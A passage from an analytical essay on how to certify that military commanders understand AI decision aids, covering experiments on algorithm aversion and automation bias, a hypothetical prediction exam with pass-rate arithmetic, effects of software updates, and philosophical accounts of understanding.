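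Two other orders in the memorandum affect how long an officer's knowledge of an aid stays correct. The White House wants the newest models to reach the forces quickly, so what officers have learned would go out of date sooner. It also wants to use contracts or other means to stop suppliers from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so at least someone in government would know when an aid had changed.

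*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the phrase about human judgment "has lacked a clear definition" and that the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it when drafting the annual defence bill in June. The draft would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These are again mostly requirements for the machine. A planned repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would be a good source of exam questions if the provision survives. Liang describes its path through the full Congress as uncertain.

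### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel on how an AI decision aid affected combat decisions. The researchers built the aid to replicate the interface and functions of one that a military uses for targeting.

*AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, meaning that people rejected or discounted advice because it came from an algorithm. This is the opposite of the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever the machine suggests. Aversion was strongest in scenarios where a strike would cause high collateral damage. When the researchers added explanations to the aid, aversion fell and people evaluated its recommendations more thoughtfully.

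A reader of Schneier's post wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know they are in a study. Press reports had described operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generates targets from databases of suspected combatants, approving its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders had decided to require before a strike. If so, operators' behavior in the field is hard to compare with soldiers' behavior in the experiment. An operator who follows a standing order to accept the system's output may not trust it at all, and the commander made the important judgment earlier, when setting the rule.

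Reduced aversion from explanations is an improvement only if the recommendations deserved acceptance, since explanations can also lead people to follow wrong advice. More thoughtful evaluation is a better sign than more acceptance, but the evidence would be stronger if the officers could also predict when the aid would recommend a bad strike.

### West Point cadets and enemy aircraft

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. The director of a compulsory course invited 529 cadets and offered them a small amount of course credit, and those who accepted took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

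Every participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In each round they gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then kept or changed their answer, though in about one round in nine they received no recommendation. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for these conditions or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right.

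| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice (guessing gives 50%) | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
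| Counted as rejecting right advice from the AI | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The main result is that cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The estimates are adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% intervals are about 4% to 12% for the cadets and 15% to 21% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less convincing. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who had already given the right answer could not count as following an adviser who agreed. The analysis seems to include such cases. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. Random advice would contradict a person's first answer only about half the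 time, so an analysis limited to disagreements would cover about 260 rounds.

If that reading is right, most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" were probably agreements, because the cadets were usually right to begin with. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discounted right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and that the cadets' education had not reduced algorithm aversion. Neither conclusion is well supported without a count of the rounds in which the aid and the person disagreed. The finding about wrong advice still holds, because the cadets had more right answers than the public, and so more chances to be talked out of one, but gave way less often.

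### Why the cadets did better

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training, but the experiment did not assign anyone to training. The researchers compared two groups that already differed, three years apart, and acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. Horowitz, one of the three researchers, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

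Skill at the task might explain part of the gap. The public scored 52% in practice, so as a group they were close to guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take the advice of a system that others have tested. The statistical model included practice scores, which made no significant difference, but five practice rounds are a poor measure of a person's skill. Someone who is right 75% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of getting three or fewer right out of five.

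General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain it either. On an index of AI background that ran from 0 to 1, cadets scored 0.41 and the public 0.25. But once the statistical model accounted for whether someone was a cadet, neither index scores nor stated trust in AI predicted whether people followed wrong advice. An earlier study by Horowitz and Kahn found that over-reliance does not fall steadily as people learn more, but follows a pattern like the overconfidence of beginners. These results suggest that teaching AI literacy may not reduce over-reliance, though the index was crude, with a knowledge component based on two quiz questions.

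The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' confidence was properly calibrated. Their behaviour was sensible, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, regardless of the description. The cadets were therefore calibrated to a claim about the aid rather than to its performance.

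The experiment had two further limits that matter for commanders. It could not measure what people miss when an aid leaves something out, such as a fourth crossing. Half of the advice it gave was also wrong, whereas a real aid would have to be much more accurate to reach a headquarters. In a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Cadets who resisted a poor aid's advice in a 12-minute survey might therefore be less alert after a month with an accurate one.

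### What a prediction question would have added

Participants in the West Point procedure never had to predict the aid's recommendation before seeing it. Their predictions would have revealed little about their understanding, because the advice was random. Even a cadet who fully understood the aid would have been right only about half the time, the same as a cadet who always expected the aid to agree with them.

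To test prediction, the researchers would first have needed an aid whose answers follow a pattern, such as labeling an aircraft "enemy" whenever its tail is hidden. Before each recommendation, the cadets would write down what they expect the aid to answer and how likely that answer is to be right. Suppose two cadets then reject the same wrong "enemy" label. One expected it because the tail was hidden. The other expected "friendly" and kept their own answer. The original analysis would have recorded both as correct rejections, although only the first had shown any knowledge of the aid.

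| What the cadet did | If the cadet foresaw the recommendation | If the recommendation was a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice | May know this weakness of the aid | Probably relied on their own identification, or distrusts the aid generally |
| Followed wrong advice | Knew the aid's habit but not that it was a mistake | Had no warning, and deferred to the aid |
| Rejected right advice | May believe that the aid is wrong in cases like this | May be treating every surprise as an error |
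| Followed right advice | May know when to rely on the aid | Changed their mind without knowing why the aid disagreed |

The "followed wrong advice" row matters most for certification. A cadet who correctly predicts the aid's answer and follows it when it is wrong understands the aid's outputs but is poor at recognizing its errors. A certification test therefore has to include questions about both what the aid will answer and whether that answer will be right.

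A prediction question could also have separated two explanations of the Israeli result. Officers were most averse to the aid when many civilians were at risk. Some may have believed that the aid gave civilian deaths too little weight, while others may have been unwilling to let any machine influence such a decision. The researchers could have shown an officer a recommendation to strike and asked what the aid would recommend if there were twenty civilians in the building instead of two. An officer who correctly answered "still strike" would have had a good reason to refuse the advice, and calling that aversion would be misleading.

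Crews have made the same kind of refusal in combat. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress. The rejection alone does not show whether the crew thought the system was unreliable in such situations or were too frightened to take in what it displayed. Better knowledge of the system might have helped if they distrusted it, but probably not if they were too frightened.

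In the tank game, which the Pentagon's research agency funded, people predicted what an AI tank would do but did not have to decide whether to follow it. A study of serving officers would have to include both tasks and use an aid whose behavior has patterns the officers could learn.

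## Designing a prediction exam for a commander

The rules described so far don't specify how to check that a commander understands an AI aid. The exam below is invented to show what such a check would take, as are the aid, its tendencies and its error rate. The aid reads a brigade staff's reports and ranks the courses of action the staff has drawn up, as in the river case. Every candidate has trained with it before the exam.

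### Which situations the certificate covers

A pass is evidence only about situations like those in the exam, so the examiners begin by listing the aid's intended uses. Suppose they list river crossings, road marches, the defence of a town and withdrawals under attack. In each of these four operations, the reports reaching the aid may be complete, late or contradictory, which makes 12 combinations. The certificate should name the combinations, because passing is no evidence that an officer can use the aid for other tasks, such as planning an amphibious landing.

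For each combination, the examiners collect cases from past exercises and operations and choose some at random, much as the American nuclear regulator chooses topics for its reactor exam.

The examiners then run each case through the exact version of the aid that candidates will use in the field. If the aid contains a language model, they have to run each case many times, because the ranking may change between runs. Suppose the aid gives its usual answer only 80% of the time. On a 20-question exam with a pass mark of 16, an officer who knew the usual answer to every question would still fail more than a third of the time.

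Dropping the unstable cases would fix the scoring but hide the fact that the aid's first choice in those cases is partly luck, which a commander needs to know. The examiners could instead put these cases in a separate part of the exam where "it could go either way" is the right answer.

### Cases the aid gets wrong

Half the items should be cases where the aid is wrong, so that candidates can't pass just by being good tacticians. But it is hard to say when a plan is wrong. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph from the US Army War College, points out that a failed plan may still have been the best one available, and that a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff borrows John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have right answers that more data can help to find, and mysteries, such as what the enemy intends, which may never have an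 answer that anyone can confirm.

The examiners should therefore count only mistakes that a competent officer could demonstrate from the facts of the case. The US Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) tells staffs to check a new course of action for feasibility, suitability and acceptability. Roughly, these mean whether the unit can do it, whether it would achieve the purpose, and whether the result would justify the losses and risk. Feasibility is the closest to a puzzle, because a plan that sends tanks over a bridge that can't hold them is wrong whatever the enemy does.

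For the other two checks, the examiners need a panel of experienced officers to judge each case without seeing the aid's ranking, and they should discard cases on which the panel disagrees. The exam will then include few misreadings of the enemy, because those cases involve mysteries, though they may be the mistakes that matter most in war.

The more accurate the aid, the more cases the panel has to judge to find enough errors for the exam. Finding 50 errors takes about 500 cases if the aid errs in 10% of them, and about 2,500 if it errs in 2%.

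A better aid does not necessarily need less of an exam. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites John Zerilli and colleagues' argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it. A deliberate search for errors, like the one Karvonen and colleagues ran on language models, would take less work than a random draw, but its results would not show how common each kind of error is.

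### Changing one fact at a time

Each item names two plans and asks whether the aid will rank one above the other, yes or no. Some items present a new case. The rest present a case with the aid's ranking, change one fact, and ask about the new ranking, a method called counterfactual simulation. When the aid gets a case wrong, the item pairs the panel's choice with the plan the aid wrongly ranked above it, so an officer who assumes the aid will rank the better plan higher will miss every one of these items. "Yes" is the right answer for half the cases the aid gets wrong and half the cases it gets right.

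The changes should be things that happen in war. The Staff Reference Guide lists events that may force a staff to revise a plan during an operation, including a failed crossing, the loss of a critical transport link, the discovery of the enemy's reserves, jamming, and enough displaced civilians on the roads to affect the unit. Changes taken from this list would avoid the oddities of Hase and Bansal's computer-edited reviews.

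In one item, a brigade has to choose between the northern ford and the town bridge. Scouts have reported enemy guns near the ford, and the aid ranks the bridge above it. The examiners then change one fact, so that jamming stops the scouts' reports from reaching the aid, and ask the commander whether the aid will now rank the ford above the bridge.

Suppose this aid treats a lack of reports about a place as a sign that nothing is wrong there. It will move the ford to the top of its ranking. A good tactician would take the same lack of reports as a warning and prefer the bridge, so the examiners count the aid's choice as one of its errors.

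The examiners could add a few items that ask the candidate to name a change that would reverse the ranking, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. They can mark each answer by entering the change into the aid and running it. They would have to limit candidates to one realistic change, because otherwise anyone could reverse the ranking with an extreme one, such as destroying every bridge on the map.

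### Predicting before looking

Candidates write down every prediction, with a confidence rating and a one-line reason, before they see any of the aid's answers to the exam cases. If the examiners revealed the answers one by one, candidates would learn about the aid during the exam, and the later items would be easier.

In a second sitting, perhaps the next day, the examiners show candidates the aid's actual rankings and ask them to accept or reject each one. Three candidates might answer the jamming item like this.

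| Candidate | Will the aid put the ford first? | Reason given | Accepts the ranking next day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | "It takes no news as good news" | No |
| B | Yes | "The ford is quicker" | Yes |
| C | No | "Losing the scouts is a bad sign" | No |

A and B get the point for prediction, and A and C get the point for rejecting a bad ranking. B's reason shows that the correct prediction was a lucky guess, which a tick-box answer would have hidden. A combined mark would give B and C the same score, so the examiners should report the two scores separately.

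Examiners could also give partial credit for predicting a plan that the aid rated nearly as highly as its first choice, as researchers have done with game-playing AI, but marking each prediction right or wrong makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

### How much a score proves

A candidate's true accuracy is the share of items they would get right if the exam never ended. The examiners see only a sample. If the exam has *n* items, the pass mark is *m* and the candidate's true accuracy is *p*, the chance of passing is

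P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* items the candidate gets right. The table gives the results for two exams that both ask for 80%.

| True accuracy | 20 items, pass mark 16 | 100 items, pass mark 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% | Practically 0% |
| 60% | 5% | Less than 0.1% |
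| 75% | 41% | 15% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% |
| 90% | 96% | 99.9% |

The short exam screens out people who are guessing and passes nearly everyone who is very good at predicting the aid's outputs, but it is unreliable for people in between. A candidate who mispredicts the aid one time in four has a 41% chance of passing. With 100 items, that chance falls to 15%, but at three minutes an item the exam takes five hours.

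The formula assumes that each item is a separate piece of evidence. If the examiners write five altered versions of one river crossing, a candidate who misunderstands that crossing may miss all five. An exam with 100 items built from 20 cases can therefore be barely more precise than one with 20 items.

The choice of cases matters as much as their number. An officer who knows nothing about the aid but always knows the correct answer can predict that the aid will give it. If the aid is right 90% of the time and the examiners use ordinary cases, this officer passes 96% of 20-item exams. If each item has a 50% chance of being an aid error, the officer passes 0.6%. If exactly ten items are aid errors, the officer always scores ten and never passes.

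Separate pass marks for the cases the aid gets right and the cases it gets wrong would better distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. If the exam has 50 of each and a candidate must predict at least 40 correctly in each half, someone with a true accuracy of 75% in both halves passes about 7% of the time, compared with 15% under a single pass mark of 80 out of 100. Someone with a true accuracy of 90% still passes 98% of the time. An officer who always predicts that the aid will give the correct answer scores 50 in one half and 0 in the other, and so fails.

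### Setting the pass mark

This strictness mostly affects candidates near the pass mark. Someone whose true accuracy is exactly 80% in both halves would pass only about a third of the time. The examiners still have reason to set a strict mark, because a weak officer who passes may approve a plan that should have been stopped, while a good officer who fails loses some days to more training and another attempt.

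A certificate is weaker evidence of skill when many of the candidates are mediocre, even if the exam is the same, so the design should also take into account who is likely to sit it. Imagine 100 candidates, of whom 40 have a true accuracy of 90%, 40 are at 75% and 20 are at 60%. The 20-item exam would pass about 56 of them, including about 18 whose true accuracy is below 80%. The 100-item exam with a single pass mark of 80 would pass about 46, including about 6 below 80%.

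Lengthening a short exam works much better than raising its pass mark. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, a candidate whose true accuracy is 75% passes only 9% of the time, but a candidate whose true accuracy is 90% fails almost one time in three.

Retakes can raise a candidate's chance of passing even if their skill doesn't improve. A candidate who predicts 75% of outputs correctly has a 41.5% chance of passing a 20-item exam on one attempt, but an 80% chance (1 − 0.585³) of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh items. An armed force that is short of certified officers will be under pressure to allow retakes, so the rules should specify how much training is required between attempts, and the record should show the number of attempts.

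None of this justifies a pass mark of 80% rather than 70% or 90%. The reactor exam uses 80%, but that is no reason to copy it for a different job. The examiners could give the exam to officers who have never seen the aid, and set the mark clearly above their scores. They could also have one group of officers both predict the aid's outputs and make decisions with its help, to find the prediction score at which they start to reliably reject its bad recommendations. Until someone does this, the certifying body should acknowledge that any pass mark is partly a convention.

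### How well officers predict one another

One could object that 80% is a lot to ask when officers may not understand even their own colleagues that well. Armies already check this kind of understanding routinely with the backbrief, in which subordinates tell the commander how they intend to carry out their mission. The US Army distinguishes it from the confirmation brief, which subordinates give right after receiving an order, before they have had time to plan. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a confirmation brief lets a commander find gaps in the plan and learn whether subordinates have understood the intent behind it.

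An experiment by Lawrence Shattuck with four active-duty US Army battalions, published in 2000, shows how much can go unnoticed in such briefings. Each battalion commander and staff spent a week writing an order for a defence. The four company commanders in each battalion then spent another week writing their own orders and briefed them back to the battalion commander.

Shattuck then presented them with two surprises. In one, something kept the companies from doing their own task, but the battalion could still achieve its wider aim. In the other, the companies finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders predicted what each subordinate would do, and the company commanders, asked separately, said what they would do.

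The battalion commanders judged that the answers matched in 17 of 32 cases (53%). In three of those cases, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected action by coincidence. In three more, the action was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six cases leaves 11 matches out of 32 (34%).

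A mark of 80% may still be fair. The company commanders could have answered in any number of ways, whereas someone guessing on yes-or-no questions would get about 50%. The battalion commanders were probably also describing what they wanted, which isn't quite the same as what they expected. And 32 cases from four battalions is a small sample. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that officers who have briefed each other thoroughly must understand each other, and a briefing by the supplier of an aid seems unlikely to do better.

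The coincidences among the six doubtful matches are a reason to ask for a written explanation with each prediction, and the generous judgments are a reason to have someone other than the candidate's own commander mark the exam.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and the longer-serving ones did not seem to match better either. With 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But the result agrees with the one for the 737 pilots, whose thousand hours on the system helped with only a few of the hard questions. Hours spent using an aid should therefore not substitute for passing the exam.

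Shattuck's procedure can also be used for training, which takes less work than an exam. A unit's executive officer writes three to five situation reports that disrupt the plan, films the commander reasoning aloud about what each subordinate should do, films the subordinates, and then plays the recordings to both. A staff could do the same with the aid in place of the subordinates. Three to five cases are far too few to certify anybody, but they would be enough to start a discussion about why the aid did something nobody expected.

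Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025), in *How a machine can understand the command intent*, tested a kind of backbrief given by the machine. Their tool processes a commander's freely written intent and shows the commander a visual summary of what it extracted. Platoon commanders of the 11th Airmobile Brigade were pleasantly surprised by how much the tool had understood. Their reaction doesn't measure how well they understood the tool, but a summary like this could help an officer predict a planning aid's output, because an aid that has extracted the wrong purpose will rank plans by how well they serve that purpose.

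### The commander, the staff officer or the team

It is not obvious who should take the exam. The staff officer at the screen sees every day how the aid behaves, while the commander may see only a slide showing the recommended plan.

Pfaff makes the case for looking at the whole group. On this view, knowledge in a headquarters comes from the interaction of people, software, communications and the situation around them, rather than from any one person. Certified pilots, for instance, know how to fly but still need a checklist to help with the mental load. When machines sort the reports, the staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time questioning what it means, which they do together. If this is right, a commander who can't predict the aid's outputs may be safe working with an operations officer who can, and an exam that tests them separately would fail a headquarters that works.

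Some arithmetic supports the argument. Suppose three officers each predict the aid correctly 75% of the time, their mistakes are unrelated, and they answer by majority vote. The group is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84.

Each officer alone has a 41% chance of passing the 20-item exam. Together they have about an 81% chance.

The condition that members' mistakes be unrelated is hard to meet. Three officers who took the same course on the same aid probably share blind spots, and if they always make the same mistakes, the vote adds nothing. A group can also pass because one member knows the answers and the others agree. The certificate would then reflect only that member's understanding, and that member may be asleep, wounded or posted elsewhere when the decision comes.

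The stronger objection is that commanders are personally responsible for what they approve. The US Army lets them delegate some decisions made during an operation to their deputies, chiefs of staff, executive officers or operations officers, but they "retain personal responsibility for all decisions". Pfaff does not dispute this, and lists accepting responsibility among the jobs that stay with humans. But a commander who is responsible for approving a recommendation and relies entirely on somebody else's knowledge of where it came from needs at least to know when to ask. The river commander, for example, has to know to question a ranking that changed just after the scouts went silent, even without knowing how the aid weighs fuel.

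Shattuck's results make relying on the team look even riskier. Company commanders often did not do what their battalion commander expected, even after briefing their plans back, so a warning about the aid may also be lost or distorted between the screen and the commander.

The most defensible arrangement is to examine both the commander and the staff officers who operate the aid. Everyone with authority to approve the aid's recommendations, including the commander's delegates, would have to pass in person. They should see each case as it would reach them, usually in a short briefing, while the staff officers see the screen. The headquarters would then run a joint exercise in which only the operator can see the sign of trouble and only the commander can stop the plan. Examiners would repeat the exercise when key people change.

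The exam takes a commander a day or two, which senior officers will resent. Giving commanders a shorter exam would not solve the problem, because a 20-item exam is equally imprecise at any rank.

### When the certificate runs out

An officer's knowledge of an aid can go out of date as soon as the aid is updated. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss cases where a new version gives a different answer to the same input and even expert users can't tell why. These users' mental model still reflects the old version. Telling users about every change would overwhelm them, telling them nothing would leave them relying on what they knew of the old version, and freezing the software would leave it out of date as the world changes.

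An update can do harm even when it improves the aid. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* reports an experiment in which online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the correct answer computed for them and earn nothing. Accepting all the advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so to make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

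Halfway through, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. Workers earned more when the new version's errors were a subset of the old ones, such as errors on small blue squares only. When it made errors of a new kind, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had never changed, because they had to relearn where it failed.

The researchers also checked whether ordinary retraining produces this problem. They trained models to predict reoffending, credit defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The later models were better at every task, but they kept between 40% and 76% of the earlier models' correct answers, depending on the task and the type of model. Penalising new errors during retraining preserved more of the old correct answers. This reduced performance only slightly at first, but preserving more answers reduced it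 further. A buyer could require the supplier to report the share of old correct answers that each update keeps.

For a prediction exam, the relevant figure is the share of outputs that changed, whether for better or worse. Say an officer predicts the old version correctly 90% of the time, and the update changes the aid's answer to a share *d* of the yes-or-no exam items. If the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the changes, their accuracy on the new version is

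0.9 × (1 − *d*) + 0.1 × *d* = 0.9 − 0.8*d*.

An update that changes one answer in eight lowers this officer's score from 90% to 80%. The examiners can find *d*, the share of answers that changed, by running the stored exam cases through the new version and counting the differences, without retesting any candidates.

After an update, examiners should count the changed answers separately for each of the 12 combinations of operation and reports. If the combinations are equally common, an update that changes 5% of all answers could change 60% of the answers about river crossings with late reports. Certificates could lapse only for the affected combinations.

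Ferrario and Hatherley describe a legal model for such a trigger. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The act exempts systems used only for military purposes, but an armed force could adopt a similar rule. Ferrario and Hatherley think the trigger is too coarse on its own, since many permitted changes still alter how people should rely on a system, and they propose lower thresholds at which users would at least be told. The commander might get a one-page notice with examples of changed rankings at the lower threshold and a new exam at the higher one.

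Relying on users to notice when an update has made a system worse would be unwise. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting a system after such an update. Experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggest that people revise their view of an AI's accuracy too little after both its successes and its failures.

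People may adapt better when they know they have a new model. In the chat logs analysed in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), users who had settled into fixed ways of writing to GPT-3.5 varied their wording again after switching to GPT-4, about as much as beginners do. Those users knew the model was new because they had chosen to switch. An officer whose aid changes during the night has no such cue, and experimenting with it during a battle would be risky.

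Moving the aid to a new theatre of war can invalidate a certificate even if the software is unchanged. The reports will describe different terrain and a different enemy, and the aid may fail in ways nobody has catalogued. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that two copies of the same system can diverge when they take in different local data or receive updates at different times. An officer certified at one headquarters may therefore move to another and find that the aid of the same name behaves differently.

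The examiners can't write a proper exam for the new theatre straight away, because they don't yet have a collection of the aid's known errors there. They could issue a provisional certificate and have staff officers record a prediction before opening each of the aid's rankings. Suppose the staff raise an alarm whenever an officer gets fewer than 16 of 20 predictions right. If the officer's accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75%, a block of 20 predictions will trigger the alarm 59% of the time. If accuracy is still 90%, about one block in 25 will trigger a false alarm.

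Such a log takes almost no effort to keep, but it tests an officer's ability to predict the aid's errors less well than the exam does. If the aid still errs in one case in ten, a block of 20 ordinary predictions will contain about two errors, and an officer who misses both can still score 18.

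## What a passing score would leave unproved

If a commander passes the exam comfortably and nobody updates the aid afterwards, the score is good evidence that the commander can predict the aid's rankings in the kinds of cases the examiners used, but weaker evidence that the commander understands the aid. The aid may also behave differently in conditions the exam didn't cover. Another worry is that an aid is of little use to people who can predict its every ranking.

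### Barometers and storms

People who watch a barometer can forecast storms without knowing what causes them. Low air pressure makes the reading fall and also brings the storm, while the reading itself has no effect on the weather. Woodward, in *Explanation*, discusses this case, which comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. If S is a storm, A is low air pressure and B is a falling barometer, then

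P(S | A and B) = P(S | A).

Once you know the pressure, knowing the barometer reading does not change the chance of a storm. Woodward points out that these probabilities don't settle what causes what, since they would be the same if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure then caused the storm. Someone could rule that out by forcing the needle down on a sunny day and seeing no clouds, but not by only watching.

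A commander could predict the aid's rankings from something that only correlates with the reason for them. Suppose the aid ranks first whichever plan has the most complete supply data. In this headquarters that is usually the operations officer's plan, because she is thorough. A commander who has noticed only that her plans come first will predict the aid well, even when it ranks a bad plan of hers first. This commander would pass an exam in which the aid is wrong half the time, which a candidate relying on tactical skill would fail, but would fail an exam that changed one fact about a plan at a time.

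| Examiners' change | Prediction based on who wrote the plan | Prediction based on supply data | Aid's new ranking of her plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete most of the supply data from her plan | Still first | No longer first | No longer first |
| Put another officer's name on her plan | No longer first | Still first | Still first |

Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, gives an older example. Long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides vary with the position and phase of the moon. They did not know why, and Salmon thinks they were right to believe they did not understand the tides. Their predictions were still reliable because the link between moon and tides stays the same from one century to the next, whereas the commander's rule fails as soon as the operations officer goes on leave.

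Memorising old cases is a cruder way to pass, and it works only if the examiners reuse them unaltered. If there are 500 old cases, each with 20 facts the examiners could alter, there are 10,000 versions with one fact changed and 95,000 with two. Nobody could memorise that many, so a candidate who gets most of them right must have some rule that produces the answers. Philosophers disagree about whether having such a rule is enough for understanding.

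### Understanding as the ability to answer what-if questions

Woodward thinks that explanations work by showing how one thing depends on another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), his theory requires an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Take the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

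E = λ / (2πε₀r),

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The formula shows that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. Painting the wire would do nothing, so its colour has no place in the explanation.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, applies a similar idea to people. He argues that understanding is an ability, not a feeling or a state of mind. People show it by controlling a thing, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to others, and all three depend on being able to say what would happen if something were different. On this view, an examiner can judge whether the picture in a commander's head is correct by what the commander can do with it, without having to guess at the picture itself.

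Ylikoski treats prediction as only one sign of understanding, but he thinks that, other things being equal, a person who can anticipate a thing more precisely and in a wider range of circumstances understands it better. This is a good argument for counterfactual simulation over forward simulation, because a candidate can often predict the output for an ordinary new case from its resemblance to old ones. Examiners with a copy of the aid can also check counterfactual predictions directly, by changing one fact in a case and running the aid again. Most scientists can't do this. A meteorologist, for example, can't rerun last Tuesday's weather with higher air pressure.

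A rule about how a system responds to changes may hold only within a certain range. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far you stretch it until it breaks. A commander might know that the aid ranks the town bridge lower as its load limit falls. But if the software ignores very small numbers as typing errors, this could be true from 70 tonnes down to 10 and false below that. An exam that never lowered the limit below 30 tonnes would not reveal the exception. The examiners should therefore vary the size of each change as well as the kind, and record the range they tried.

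### Whether the reasons matter too

Other philosophers would say that a commander also has to grasp why the aid ranks plans as it does. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, retells Duncan Pritchard's story of a child whose house has burned down. The fire chief tells the child that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child knows the cause but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard concludes that the child does not understand why the house burned down.

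Grimm also describes an example from Alison Hills. Suppose someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. That person may have nothing to say when asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions. Hills takes this to show that one can know the reason for something without understanding it.

An officer could be in the same position after a supplier's briefing. If the supplier explains that the aid puts the town bridge first because it gives weight to speed, the officer can repeat this in an exam and earn the mark for a correct reason. The officer may still be unable to say what the aid would do if the bridge were slow to reach and the ford were dangerous. Asking for reasons therefore can't replace asking what-if questions, and Hills's example supports asking them as much as Ylikoski's account does.

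The two views are closer than they look. Grimm distinguishes accepting a statement about a cause from grasping the relationship itself, and compares this with arithmetic. You can trust a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293, and even be told that this is necessarily so, without seeing that the sum could not be anything else. On his account, a person who grasps a causal relationship grasps "how certain changes will lead, or fail to lead, to other changes". It would be odd if someone who grasped that could not answer any what-if questions.

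Pritchard's demand for some idea of how the cause produces the effect is harder to meet. Many philosophers of biology hold a similar view. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a randomised trial can show that a drug brings about recovery without showing how, and that on a common view a correct account of inputs and outputs does not describe a mechanism. Carl Craver considers a famous model of the nerve impulse incomplete because it left out the molecules that open and close channels in the cell's membrane. Other philosophers reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation.

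By Craver's standard, nobody understands a large learned model well enough to pass, not even the engineers who trained it. A certifying body can't use a standard that everybody fails, and requiring a person to step through every calculation had the same problem. The what-if view gives the body something to measure, and that kind of understanding seems more useful to a commander. Someone who can correctly say which changes would reverse a ranking can act on that, even without a theory of neural networks.

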